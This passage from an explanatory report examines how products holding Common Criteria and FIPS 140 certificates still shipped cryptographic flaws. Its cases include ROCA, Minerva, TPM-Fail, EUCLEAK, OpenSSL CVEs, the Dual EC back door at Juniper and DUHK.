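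The points table is poorly suited to an attack like this because it has a row for time but none for money. An attacker who rents ten times as many computers finishes ten times sooner, so the attack scores fewer points for the same amount of computation. Breaking a 1024-bit key costs less than a pair of shoes in total, so the omission hardly matters for keys of that size.

Evaluators could have found the pattern as the researchers did, by running a statistical test on exported keys, without opening a chip. Not everyone who had to rely on the code could inspect it. Nemec and colleagues note that Infineon supplied the library only in compiled form, without source code, even for certification.

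### How one chip's certificate supports many others

An identity card has several layers. One company makes the chip, another writes the operating system, and perhaps a third writes the application that signs documents. Examining every layer for each new card would be slow and expensive, so the Common Criteria authorities allow composite certification. A laboratory first evaluates the chip. The laboratory that later evaluates the card relies on the chip's certificate and checks only that the card uses the chip as the chip's maker prescribes.

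Composite certification avoids a lot of repeated work and lets experts in chip hardware examine the chip. But if the first laboratory misses a flaw, the second has no reason to look for it. An identity card with a chip certificate, an operating-system certificate and its own certificate has not had its random primes independently examined three times, and may have had them examined only once.

In *Chain of trust*, a study of references between certificates, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) found that 62 percent of certified smart cards reuse a component from another certified product. The certificate with the most dependants, BSI-DSZ-CC-0813-2012, belonged to an Infineon chip with the ROCA library, and 77 other products relied on it directly or indirectly. In November 2023, the ten most relied-upon products, all chips, supported 23 percent of smart cards with a valid certificate.

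The German and Dutch authorities try to limit the danger by requiring the oldest certificate in a chain to be re-evaluated every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues estimate that 1 percent of Dutch composite certificates and 23 percent of German ones relied on an evaluation older than that, although some reassessments may have gone unpublished. The rule helps against new attack methods only if evaluators think to try them on the right component. Infineon's library had been in chips since 2012 at the latest, which was long enough for three 18-month deadlines to pass before anyone reported ROCA.

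A card can also reference Infineon's chip without having the flaw, because a card maker can buy the chip and write its own library. Nemec and colleagues tested 13 bank cards from four European countries. Six reported an Infineon chip, and none had a key with the pattern that identifies the flaw.

#### Why Estonia found out late

In June 2017 an Austrian provider of electronic health services sent EU member states a memo about ROCA. Janovsky and colleagues reconstruct what an Estonian official could have learned from it. The memo named two versions of CardOS, a smart-card operating system, and the company that sold it. It mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library but did not name Infineon.

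A reader could have followed the certificates of those two products to the certificates of two Infineon chips, and from there to more than a hundred products whose certificates referred to them. The Estonian card was not among those products because it used a different Infineon chip, which had its own certificate and shared only the library with the other two. References between certificates run from card to chip, not between chips that share software. To find the Estonian card, someone would have had to guess that the library was at fault and then look up every chip that contained it.

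The Estonian government learned that its cards were vulnerable only at the beginning of September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could use them to vote online. The public record of the vulnerability, CVE-2017-15361, initially gave the exact version of the library, but it was not much help either because it mentioned only TPMs and mostly listed laptop models.

Janovsky and colleagues built their search tool partly for such cases. A search for the version number on the official Common Criteria site found 32 certificates. Their tool linked 16 directly to the CVE and found another 119 that referred to those. The tool would also have missed the Estonian card in an automatic search that started from the memo, because a person had to realise that the library was the common factor. With ROCA, owners could at least test their own public keys. Most chip flaws can't be detected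 this way, so the certificates may be the only public record of which products share a component.

### Minerva and TPM-Fail

In 2019, two groups of researchers showed that the time a chip takes to sign can reveal its private key. Both studied ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves that uses much shorter keys than RSA. For each signature the device picks a new random number *k*, called the nonce, which it must keep secret and never use again. From *k* it computes a number *r*, and then

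*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *r*·*d*) mod *n*

where *d* is the private key, *h* is a digest of the message and *n* is a public constant. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anybody who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula and compute *d*, because every other number in it is public.

To get *r*, the device multiplies a point on the curve by the nonce *k*. A simple program does this one binary digit at a time, starting from the first 1. If *k* begins with eight zeros, the program skips them and finishes slightly sooner. An attacker who measures the time can therefore tell which nonces were short.

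A nonce that begins with eight zero bits gives the attacker about eight bits of information about *d*, even though the rest of the nonce remains unknown. A typical key has 256 bits, so in principle 32 signatures with such nonces are enough to determine it, and a mathematical technique called lattice reduction can combine them. One nonce in 256 begins with eight zeros, so the attacker would need to watch about 8,000 signatures. Better methods need fewer signatures because they also use nonces with fewer leading zeros. Measurement noise raises the number again, because the attacker will mistake some long nonces for short ones.

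In *Minerva*, Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues (2020) recovered a 256-bit key from 500 signatures in a noise-free simulation. They needed 1,200 signatures for a software library and 2,100 for a smart card, the Athena IDProtect. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2020) recovered the key from Intel's firmware TPM after about 1,300 signatures, in less than two minutes, and from a separate TPM chip made by STMicroelectronics after fewer than 40,000. They also extracted a server's key over a network by timing 45,000 connections.

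#### A card that probably called the wrong function

The Athena card had a FIPS 140-2 certificate and a French Common Criteria certificate, ANSSI-CC-2012/23. It was a composite product whose signing code came from the chip maker Atmel's cryptographic toolbox, which had an earlier certificate, DCSSI-2009/11. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the toolbox's Security Target listed a secure set of elliptic-curve functions and a fast set that had no protection against power analysis, a way of reading secrets from a chip's electricity use. The card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake.

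If so, the leak contradicts the card's certificate but not Atmel's, because Atmel had documented that the fast functions were unprotected. The card was meant to protect a signing key, and an attacker could recover that key by timing the card's operations. Composite certification is supposed to catch this kind of mistake. The laboratory that examined the card did not have to evaluate the toolbox again, but it did have to check that the card used the toolbox properly.

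Janovsky and colleagues later used their search tool to find 32 certificates that refer directly to affected versions of the toolbox. The certified products may be vulnerable or may use the secure functions, and the public documents do not always show which.

#### A TPM that did not need a laboratory to break

The STMicroelectronics ST33TPHF2ESPI chip with firmware version 73.04 also had a FIPS 140-2 certificate and a French Common Criteria certificate (ANSSI-CC-2018/41, at EAL4+). Moghimi and colleagues named only ANSSI-CC-2018/41, but Janovsky and colleagues matched the vulnerable firmware to six certificates.

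Even without the plus, EAL4 requires resistance to attacks that score below 21 points. TPM-Fail scores about 18 on the smart-card table by a rough, unofficial estimate, which would contradict the Common Criteria certificate, though by only three points. Devising the attack accounts for 11 points, for more than a month of an expert's time with a standard computer. Repeating it accounts for the other 7, assuming that a proficient programmer can collect the signatures within a day, which is possible if the chip signs a few times per second. Buyers would expect a TPM to withstand this attacker, because it is meant to keep its keys from other software on the same computer.

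FIPS 140-2 does not require a cryptographic module to resist timing attacks. Vendors must document any such defence they choose to claim, so these attacks contradict a FIPS certificate only if the vendor claimed a defence against them.

### EUCLEAK

In 2017, Nemec and colleagues suggested that owners of devices with the ROCA flaw could switch from RSA to elliptic-curve keys. They had found no vulnerability in how Infineon's library generated those keys. But the library had already had a leak in how it signed with them for about seven years.

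The leak came from computing *k*<sup>−1</sup>, a term in the signature formula. This is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* modulo *n*, and finding it is called modular inversion. Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides repeatedly until the remainder is zero. The number of divisions depends on the input. Inverting 8 modulo 17 takes two (17 by 8, then 8 by 1), but inverting 5 takes three (17 by 5, 5 by 2, then 2 by 1). Inverting 256-bit numbers takes many more, and their timing depends on the secret nonce. A constant-time program would take the same time for every input.

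As a precaution, Infineon's chip multiplied the nonce *k* by a random 32-bit number, called a mask, before inverting it, so that an observer would see the timing of the masked number and not of *k*. But Roche explains in *EUCLEAK* that an attacker can work out the entire masked nonce from the timing. The mask has only about four billion possible values, so a computer can try them all, and the right one gives *k* and then the private key.

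This leak is more powerful than the one in Minerva because the attacker learns a whole nonce, not just its length. According to NinjaLab, a few minutes of measurements close to the chip are enough. But the attacker needs physical access to the device, expensive equipment, custom software and considerable skill. Attacking a login key also requires detailed knowledge of the target account, according to Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware*. A successful attacker can copy the key and log in as its owner.

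#### How Roche found it

Secure chips are difficult to study from the outside because the owner can't load test programs or choose the keys. Roche got around this by using the Feitian A22, a programmable card. Its chip is similar to the one in the YubiKey 5, a popular login key made by Yubico. He worked out Infineon's method on the card, then repeated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci. He confirmed that two newer Infineon products, the Optiga Trust M and the Optiga TPM, had the same flaw.

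In 2021, researchers also practised on a programmable card before extracting a private key from Google's Titan login key, which contains an NXP chip. They found several programmable cards with similar NXP chips by searching public Common Criteria reports, which Janovsky and colleagues cite as a use of certification documents in research. The points an evaluation gives for the difficulty of obtaining open samples can therefore drop after the evaluation ends. Even if a maker guards its own test devices closely, anyone can practise on the chip once another company sells a programmable card that contains it.

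#### Fourteen years and about eighty evaluations

According to NinjaLab, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level of vulnerability analysis. NinjaLab believed that every existing version of Infineon's library was vulnerable.

Eighty evaluations in a row missed the flaw, but some of the laboratories may not have searched the inversion code. Evaluators can reuse parts of one evaluation in another when products from the same family share components. If the first laboratory accepted the mask as sufficient protection, later ones had little incentive to reopen the question. Infineon's engineers clearly expected somebody to observe the inversion, since they masked the nonce. The weakness was in an operation that specialists had thought about, which makes it more troubling than a forgotten test function.

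EUCLEAK contradicts the Common Criteria certificates that covered the library and claimed AVA_VAN.5 if the attack scores below 31 points, as it does on the illustrative score of 24. A certification body that gave more points for both expertise and equipment could reach 32 and conclude that the chips had met their claim. The verdict on EUCLEAK therefore depends on how someone scores the attack after the fact, whereas the verdict on ROCA depends on what Infineon claimed about its library.

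#### Repairs and a later reproduction

NinjaLab began disclosing the flaw on 19 April 2024. SC Media reports that Infineon confirmed on 26 July that it had written and tested a patch, and that Yubico published a statement on 3 September. Yubico's list of affected products included the YubiKey 5, YubiKey Bio and Security Key lines and the YubiHSM 2, a device for storing a company's keys.

YubiKeys with firmware 5.7, dated 6 May 2024, use a library that Yubico wrote itself. Yubico presumably started work on the library before the disclosure began, and for other reasons, since only 17 days separate the two dates. Owners cannot install new firmware on a YubiKey, so the older ones still have Infineon's code. NinjaLab still advised people to keep using them, because a login key protects against fake login pages, which are a far more common danger than a thief with an electromagnetic probe.

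NinjaLab also noted that, to its knowledge, Infineon's patched library had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. For a time, a card maker that needed a certificate had to choose between the certified library, which had a known leak, and the patched one, which was not certified. Replacing the chip's library also does not update the cards built on it, because each composite product has its own certificate, which covers a fixed version.

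In late 2024 a client asked NCC Group, a security consultancy, to repeat the attack. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the company's hardware team did so. The team had Roche's published account to work from, the situation that the second column of points is meant to measure. A consultancy could take this on as a commercial job, which is some reason to keep the points for repeating the attack low.

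## OpenSSL and FIPS 140 validation

Several of the chips that leaked keys also had a FIPS 140 certificate. A FIPS 140 laboratory checks that a cryptographic module meets a fixed list of requirements. It does not score attacks, and it does not have to search for unknown flaws. FIPS 140 is therefore about as close as a real scheme comes to Herley's list of goals.

Programs all over the internet use OpenSSL to encrypt connections and check signatures. Its developers publish a table of every CVE since version 3.0.0 and mark whether each one affects the part that goes through FIPS 140 validation. About one in eleven does, and most of the others are in code that the validation doesn't cover, although users of the validated part also run that code every day.

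### What the laboratory and the government check

NIST and its Canadian partner began validating modules against the current standard, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020. NIST's web page *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), last reviewed in November 2026, reports over 1,000 active modules.

FIPS 140 has four levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms and self-tests but no physical protection beyond the ordinary. At level 2, opening the device must leave visible traces. At level 3, the device must detect the opening and erase its keys, and at level 4 it must also protect against attacks from any side and against abnormal temperatures and voltages. A higher level mainly means that the keys in a stolen device are harder to reach, and it is weak evidence about bugs in the code. OpenSSL's module is at level 1 because it is software and has no physical enclosure to protect.

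The module is a single file, called fips.so on Linux. It encrypts data, computes digests, makes and checks signatures, and generates keys. The rest of OpenSSL is outside the boundary, including the code that runs TLS (the protocol behind secure web pages) and the code that reads digital certificates.

The laboratory tests each algorithm on inputs for which NIST knows the right outputs. The SHA-256 digest of the text "abc", for example, must begin with ba7816bf. The laboratory also reads the source code, tests the module's functions and checks the vendor's documents. It then reports to the government program, whose reviewers question the laboratory and the vendor before issuing a certificate. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, slides from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) warns vendors that "close enough" does not count and that they need to conform completely.

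The module also tests itself whenever a program loads it. OpenSSL's Security Policy for the module, the public document that explains what was validated and how to install it, describes the sequence. The module computes a keyed checksum of its own file and compares it with a value stored at installation. It then runs operations whose correct results are known, such as decrypting a fixed message with AES and signing another with RSA. If any result is wrong, the module rejects every request until someone reloads it. Whenever it generates a key pair, it also checks that the two keys work together.

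These start-up tests are good at catching damaged files and faulty processors. They are weak against an intruder, because the configuration file stores the checksum's key unencrypted alongside the expected value, and anyone who can rewrite both that file and the module can make an altered module pass. They also catch few programming mistakes, since code that gave the right answers in the laboratory will normally give them again at every start.

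### What the certificate leaves to others

NIST's *Certificate #4985* (2025), for version 3.1.2 of the OpenSSL module, includes the caveat "No assurance of the minimum strength" of the keys the module generates, because the module gets its randomness from the program that calls it. If that program supplies predictable numbers, the module will make predictable keys even if its own code has no errors. Some validated random number generators have turned out to be predictable. The calling program is also responsible for using the module's functions in the right order.

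The laboratory tested version 3.1.2 on two models of Dell laptop and two Mac Minis, under five operating systems. OpenSSL did not extend its claim of validation to any other machine. A bank that uses the module on a rented cloud server is therefore running the validated code on hardware that the laboratory did not test for the certificate.

FIPS 140-3 has a section on side channels, which it calls non-invasive attacks, but the validation program does not currently apply it, so defences against timing attacks remain optional, as they were under FIPS 140-2. OpenSSL's Security Policy nevertheless describes constant-time code, written so that "the variations in execution time cannot be traced back to the key", and claims that the module mixes random values into RSA, DSA and ECDSA operations to make timing attacks difficult.

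### Counting the flaws

OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists 99 CVEs as of 10 September 2026. It marks 9 as affecting the FIPS module and 89 as not affecting it. It marks the remaining one as "maybe" because the faulty code is hard to reach from inside the module's boundary.

| Year in the CVE number | Flaws | Affecting the FIPS module |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 15 | 1, plus the "maybe" |
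| 2023 | 18 | 3 |
| 2024 | 9 | 2 |
| 2025 | 14 | 0 |
| 2026, to 10 September | 41 | 3 |

For 2025 and 2026 together, the share is 3 in 55, or about 5 percent. One of the three exists only in the version 3.6 module, which has no certificate, so only two affected a validated module.

One of the two, CVE-2026-31790, is in a method for agreeing on a key, in which one party encrypts a random secret with the other's RSA public key. If the encryption fails, the module may return leftover contents of the computer's memory, which the program could then send to the other party. OpenSSL's workaround is to check the other party's public key before encrypting, which suggests that an attacker triggers the flaw by sending a bad key. *CERTFR-2026-AVI-0403* (2026), a notice from the French government's computer emergency team, CERT-FR, lists the FIPS modules of versions 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 as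 affected. These include every version for which OpenSSL then held a certificate.

The other, CVE-2026-42770, is in Diffie-Hellman key agreement, in which two parties exchange public values and each combines the other's value with a secret number. The public values have to come from a safe group, described by a prime *p* and a second number *q*. A value *y* belongs to the group if *y*<sup>*q*</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. The module made this check with the *q* that the other party sent instead of its own.

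For example, suppose *p* is 23 and *q* is 11. The value 2 passes the check because 2<sup>11</sup> is 2048, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The value 22 fails because 22<sup>11</sup> leaves 22. But an attacker can send 22 and pass the check by claiming that *q* is 2, since 22<sup>2</sup> is 484, which leaves 1. The victim then raises 22 to the power of the secret number and gets 1 if the secret is even or 22 if it is odd. The attacker can tell which from the victim's next encrypted message, and so learns one bit of the secret. An attacker could learn more by using other small groups if the victim reuses the same secret.

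Known-answer tests are unlikely to find either flaw, because they check that the module computes the right result from proper inputs, and both attacks depend on improper ones. A laboratory can also test a module with improper inputs, but there are far more of them than anyone will think to try.

#### A timing leak in a module that claimed to prevent one

The clearest conflict with a certificate is CVE-2024-13176, a timing side channel in ECDSA, the signature method that Minerva and TPM-Fail attacked. OpenSSL fixed it in version 3.1.8 of the library, but the certified module is version 3.1.2. NIST issued the certificate in March 2025, after the flaw had received its CVE number.

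By the rule from the keypad lock, this leak contradicts the certificate, at least if the Security Policy counts as part of what NIST certified, because OpenSSL had claimed that nobody could trace timing differences back to the key, and the leak is inside the boundary and in the certified version. The laboratory has a fair excuse, because the program did not apply its own section on side channels. OpenSSL advises against making ECDSA signatures with the module where an attacker can be running in the same data centre, which is a routine situation for cloud customers because they share data centres with strangers.

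CVE-2026-31790 is harder to judge. A module that returns leftover memory after a failed encryption is plainly faulty, and OpenSSL treats it as such. But the Security Policy makes the calling program responsible for calling functions in the correct order, and one could argue that a careful program would have checked the key first.

### Outside the boundary

A "no" in OpenSSL's table means only that a flaw does not affect the FIPS module; the flaw can still be serious. CVE-2026-28387, for example, is marked "no" but could be worse for a computer's owner than any flaw marked "yes". It is in code that a program uses to check a server's identity against records in the internet's name system. Under an unusual combination of settings, the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, which can crash the program or even let an attacker run code.

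CVE-2026-28388 is in the code that reads lists of revoked digital certificates. If a program has a particular option switched on, it crashes when a list lacks a number it should contain. An attacker can use the flaw to crash the program but not to steal anything. Both flaws are outside the boundary because FIPS 140 covers the mathematics of a signature but not the decision about whose signature to trust.

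Some entries are marked "no" for reasons unrelated to the boundary. OpenSSL marks CVE-2021-4160 and CVE-2022-2097 "no" because they affect types of processor that the validation did not cover, and CVE-2022-2274 because the bug first appeared in a version that was never validated. For the first two, a "no" does not mean that the module is unaffected when it runs on those processors.

The same gap exists in hardware. Ryan Hurst, a security engineer, built a searchable dataset of the public FIPS 140-3 records and described a pattern he found in it in *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, a July 2026 post on his blog, Unmitigated Risk. Several validated devices start up with a program called U-Boot, which in some of them checks the firmware's signature. Researchers at the security company Binarly found flaws in how U-Boot reads the firmware file before and around that check. The signature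 mathematics was sound, but an attacker could influence the data it worked on. Hurst advises Binarly, as he discloses, so he has some interest in concluding that buyers need more analysis of shipped code, but the example does support that conclusion.

Lawlor recommends that vendors choose the "smallest usable boundary" and tells them that there are "no brownie points for larger scope". This is sensible advice from a laboratory whose customers want a certificate quickly, and a small module is easier to test properly. But the scheme therefore rewards vendors for claiming less, which was the worry about training an AI system on certificates.

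The low share of flaws inside the boundary does not show that validation works, either. Validated code may have fewer flaws because laboratories checked it, or because cryptographers have studied its algorithms for decades. The code outside the boundary that reads complicated files from untrusted sources also offers more chances for mistakes. OpenSSL's table is not enough to separate these explanations, and it includes only flaws that somebody found.

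### Flaws reported by AISLE and Anthropic staff

More than half of the flaws in the table have numbers from 2025 or 2026. AI systems became much better at finding software flaws over the same period, but the table does not list who found each flaw or what tools they used, so it cannot show whether AI caused the increase.

The CVE records for individual flaws give names and employers but not methods. On 7 April 2026 OpenSSL published seven flaws, and at least three came from researchers at AISLE, a company that develops AI tools for security. Stanislav Fort and Pavel Kohout of AISLE share the credit for CVE-2026-28386 with Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, the AI developer. They also wrote its fix. Igor Morgenstern, also of AISLE, reported the flaws in the identity check and in the revocation lists, and wrote the fix for the revocation-list flaw. The records therefore do not establish that an AI system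 found any of these three flaws or wrote either fix.

OpenSSL rated all three "Low", but the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored them 9.1, 8.1 and 7.5 out of 10. They disagree most about CVE-2026-28386, a flaw that lets one mode of AES read up to 15 bytes past the end of its input on certain Intel-type processors. CISA assumed a serious loss of confidentiality when it scored the flaw. OpenSSL says that the extra bytes never reach the output and that the worst result is a crash, which can happen only if the input ends exactly at the edge of a block of memory. OpenSSL's rating seems better supported here.

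Of the three flaws, only this one is inside the boundary, and it exists only in the unvalidated 3.6 module. None of the three therefore affected a module with a certificate. This flaw also shows a limit of known-answer tests that is unrelated to bad inputs. The module returns the correct ciphertext while reading memory it should not touch, so a test that only compares outputs would not detect the flaw.

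### Nineteen months from release to certificate

OpenSSL 3.5, released in April 2025, was the first version with post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. That October, OpenSSL (2025) announced that it had submitted version 3.5.4 of the module and that only the government's review remained. The certificate followed in November 2026, about 19 months after the release and 13 after the submission, according to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026). It covers module version 3.5.9, which comes after the releases that fixed both 2026 flaws in validated modules. The previous validation took even longer. OpenSSL (2025) started it in 2022 and received the certificate for version 3.1.2 in March 2025.

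Most of that time is spent waiting in the government queue. Lawlor estimated that the queue takes 13 to 15 months, while the laboratory's work on a level 1 module takes two to four. He also estimated that about 15 people handled the whole program. On 24 September 2025, they had 236 modules in process, and another 243 were still at the laboratories.

The program tried several ways to shorten the queue. It issued provisional certificates in 2024, but by Lawlor's account they made little difference. In autumn 2025 it planned shorter, focused reviews for some modules, such as level 1 software, and aimed for a six-month queue by the end of the year and none by mid-2026. Reviewers kept working through the partial government shutdown that followed, but the staff who process fees did not, and NIST does not begin a review until the laboratory has paid.

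By 30 November 2026 the queue was much shorter. NIST listed 181 modules in process, with 13 of them waiting for a review to begin. Nine of those had joined the queue since 28 October. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had joined in 2025, and an unpaid fee could explain their delay. The oldest review in progress had started on 30 July. NIST's list does not show how much of the improvement came from the focused reviews. If they account for most of it, vendors waited less because the second check on the laboratory's work was lighter.

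A faster program still leaves users of new algorithms with few choices. In December 2026, Hurst found that 23 of the 854 records in his dataset covered either of the two main post-quantum algorithms, and 17 of those were for software. The 23 records don't represent 23 independent pieces of code, because OpenSSL lets companies obtain certificates for its unchanged module under their own names. One flaw can therefore affect products with many certificates, as happened with Infineon's library.

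### Patching or staying validated

When someone finds a flaw in a validated module, a federal agency must choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a patched version without a certificate, as card makers had to after EUCLEAK. OpenSSL's *README FIPS* tells users who need validation to build the module only from certified versions, and explains that validation takes too long to repeat for every minor release.

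OpenSSL's design removes most of the conflict. Because the module is a separate file, an agency can run the validated 3.1.2 module with a newer version of the library. It can then fix nearly all the flaws in the table, including those in TLS and in the code that reads digital certificates, without changing the module.

Five of the nine flaws inside the module became known after version 3.1.2 was released and appear to affect it. OpenSSL suggests workarounds for them, but one workaround can require another. To avoid the leak of leftover memory, a program should check the other party's public key before using it. But in version 3.1.2, the function that checks keys has two flaws that let an attacker tie up the computer with an enormous key. So the program has to check the key's length, then check the key, then encrypt. Every application that uses this method has to follow that order, whereas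 a patch would have fixed the problem once, in the module.

The program allows for updates. The Security Policy for 3.1.2 states that a new CVE does not require immediate re-validation, that users may update the module in the field if the flaw is serious enough, and that OpenSSL will generally bundle fixes into a later validated release. A vendor can also submit a corrected module for review. A certificate can therefore stay active for years while the list of known flaws in its module grows. NIST updated the record for 3.1.2 in November 2025 and left its end date at March 2030.

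Certificates expire on schedule, whatever the state of the code. NIST's *Certificate #4282*, for OpenSSL's older FIPS 140-2 module, had an end date of 21 September 2026, when all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to a historical list. From then until the November certificate, 3.1.2 was the only module for which OpenSSL itself held an active certificate. Its flaws were public, and the corrected version was still under review.

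Some vendors promise to keep their validated modules updated. On 11 March, Chainguard (2026), a company that supplies prepared software packages, announced its own validated module based on OpenSSL 3.4. It advertised "zero known CVEs" and promised to submit an update for every flaw inside the module's boundary, however minor. Less than four weeks later, OpenSSL disclosed CVE-2026-31790, which affects the 3.4 module. Unless Chainguard had changed that code, its promise now required it to submit an update. The promise is better than a static certificate, but a submitted update still has to wait for the government's review.

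Customers who buy a finished product often can't make the choice. Hurst points out that a manufacturer may have built OpenSSL into the product's own program file, sometimes in several copies. Updating OpenSSL on the computer then doesn't update the copies in the product, and the customer has to wait for the manufacturer to release a new build.

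## Validated random number generators that could be predicted

OpenSSL's module takes its randomness from the program that calls it, so its certificate does not cover the quality of that randomness. Many validated devices generate their own random numbers, and the laboratory examines the generator along with the rest of the module. In three cases, an attacker could work out the numbers from a generator that had passed. NIST had approved a generator that could contain a back door, some manufacturers had built a fixed key into their code, and one manufacturer's self-tests left predictable data where the first random values should have been.

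A device usually collects a little randomness from a physical source, such as electrical noise, and uses it to set a secret number called the state. A program called a pseudorandom number generator turns the state into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the state can run the same program and get the same numbers, including those the device will use as private keys.

Devices also publish some of their random numbers. When two machines set up an encrypted connection, each sends the other a fresh nonce, which is public, unlike the nonce in an ECDSA signature, which must stay secret. Someone who sees this part of a generator's output must not be able to work out the rest.

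### Dual_EC_DRBG

The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, which works with points on an elliptic curve. Adding two points gives another point, and *s*·*Q* means *Q* added to itself *s* times. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. From a state *s*, the generator computes

output = *x*(*s*·*Q*), without its first two bytes

next state = *x*(*s*·*P*)

where *x* means the point's first coordinate, a number of 32 bytes. Suppose somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *d*·*Q*. They see an output, reconstruct the point *s*·*Q*, and multiply it by *d*:

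*d*·(*s*·*Q*) = *s*·(*d*·*Q*) = *s*·*P*

The first coordinate of the result is the generator's next state, and anyone who knows that state can compute everything the generator will produce. The two missing bytes leave only 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can try one by one and check against later output.

The same trick works with small numbers if each power is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Take *Q* = 5 and *d* = 3, so that *P* is the remainder of 5<sup>3</sup>, which is 10. From state 7, the generator outputs the remainder of 5<sup>7</sup>, which is 17, and moves to the remainder of 10<sup>7</sup>, which is 14. An attacker who knows *d* and sees the 17 can compute the remainder of 17<sup>3</sup>, which is also 14, and so predict the next output, the remainder of 5<sup>14</sup>, which is 13.

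Whoever chooses the points can pick *d* first and use it to derive one point from the other. Anyone else would have to compute *d* from *P* and *Q*, and a practical way to do that would break elliptic-curve cryptography in general.

#### From the warning to the withdrawal

NIST published Dual EC in June 2006 as one of the generators in its standard SP 800-90. Niederhagen notes in the slides *Dual EC* that this also brought it into FIPS 140-2, and that researchers had already pointed out weaknesses in it. Shumow and Ferguson, both Microsoft employees, presented the attack with *d* at a cryptography conference in August 2007. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they objected that the standard gave the constant *Q* without stating where it came from. They showed that a suitable *d* must exist, but not that anybody had it.

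That November, Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised readers not to use the generator "under any circumstances" and said it was too slow for anyone to choose willingly. Some members of the standards committees had known of the problem earlier. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a page by researchers who study the affair, cites 2013 slides in which John Kelsey of NIST wrote that someone first raised the problem at a meeting of X9, the US committee for financial standards.

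NIST kept the generator in its standard for almost eight more years. In 2013 the *New York Times* and ProPublica, drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had subverted the generator. NIST removed it in June 2015.

The attack is established mathematics, but the evidence that the NSA holds *d* is indirect. Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018), in *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*, point out that nobody has published the leaked document that names Dual EC, and that outsiders cannot verify the allegation. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) presents a more detailed current theory and includes a request for a public account from NIST. In this theory, NIST had let programs mix additional input into the state, which broke the back door, and the NSA then persuaded NIST to change the standard so that the back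 door worked again.

A Dual EC module passed the laboratory's known-answer tests if it computed *s*·*Q* and *s*·*P* correctly, and the attack relies on those same calculations. More thorough testing would only have confirmed that any back door would work. By the rule from the keypad lock, such a module did not contradict its certificate, because it used an approved generator, as its maker had claimed.

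#### Juniper's changed constant

Juniper Networks used Dual EC in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices, which connect offices over encrypted links called virtual private networks (VPNs). In 2013 Juniper said the weakness did not affect its customers because it used "self-generated basis points" (quoted in CIO) instead of the standard's *Q*. It also said it used Dual EC only to seed a second generator, ANSI X9.31, which produced the numbers that programs received.

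In December 2015 Juniper announced that a code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS that could let a knowledgeable attacker decrypt VPN traffic. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reports that the change that made this possible only replaced a few constants, including Juniper's *Q*. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) reports that the intruder had also added a way to log in remotely as an administrator.

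The second generator should have hidden Dual EC's output and made a new *Q* useless, but it never ran in the default configuration. A loop was supposed to fill a 32-byte buffer with X9.31 output and stop when a counter passed 31. Just before the loop, the program took fresh seed values from Dual EC, using the same buffer and counter. This left the buffer full of raw Dual EC output and the counter at 32, so the loop exited without generating any X9.31 output.

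Juniper had introduced this bug in 2008, in the same release that added Dual EC. That release also lengthened the nonces, which the device sends unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32. The attack needs at least 26 bytes, and Checkoway and colleagues knew of no cryptographic advantage to nonces longer than 20. Another change usually made the device generate its nonces before its secret keys, so an attacker could use the nonces to compute the keys. The researchers put their own *Q* into a real NetScreen device and decrypted a VPN session using only that session's traffic.

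Somebody changed *Q* without Juniper's authorisation, and ScreenOS had been vulnerable since 2008 to anyone who knew the matching *d*. The researchers do not know whether anyone had the *d* for Juniper's original *Q*, and do not identify the intruder. Juniper declined to disclose more about the intrusion. A shared counter is an ordinary programming mistake, and each of the 2008 changes could have an innocent explanation. Together, the changes gave an attacker almost ideal conditions, which is grounds for suspicion but does not show who was responsible.

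At least one device with ScreenOS 6.2, the SSG 140, had a FIPS 140-2 certificate. Juniper named X9.31 as the generator in the device's Security Policy. If the validated configuration kept the default setting, then, contrary to the certificate, X9.31 never produced any of the device's random numbers. A known-answer test of the X9.31 code would still have passed, because that code worked correctly. The check for repeated output that FIPS required would not have caught the problem either, because Juniper had put it inside a loop that never ran.

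### DUHK

Manufacturers used the X9.31 generator for decades. It encrypts the current time and mixes the result with the state. If *E* means encryption with a key *K*, *T* is the time, *V* is the state and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit, one step of the generator is

*I* = *E*(*T*)

output *R* = *E*(*I* ⊕ *V*)

next state = *E*(*R* ⊕ *I*)

The key *K* stays the same at every step. An attacker who knows it can decrypt *R* to get *I* ⊕ *V*, guess the time, compute *I*, and cancel it out to get *V*. Every guess gives some value for *V*, so the attacker checks the guesses against a second block of output to find the right one.

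John Kelsey and three colleagues described this weakness in 1998. But in its description of the generator, NIST told manufacturers only to reserve *K* for generating random numbers, and did not say how to choose it or keep it unpredictable. A manufacturer could write the same key into the code of every device it sold and still get a certificate.

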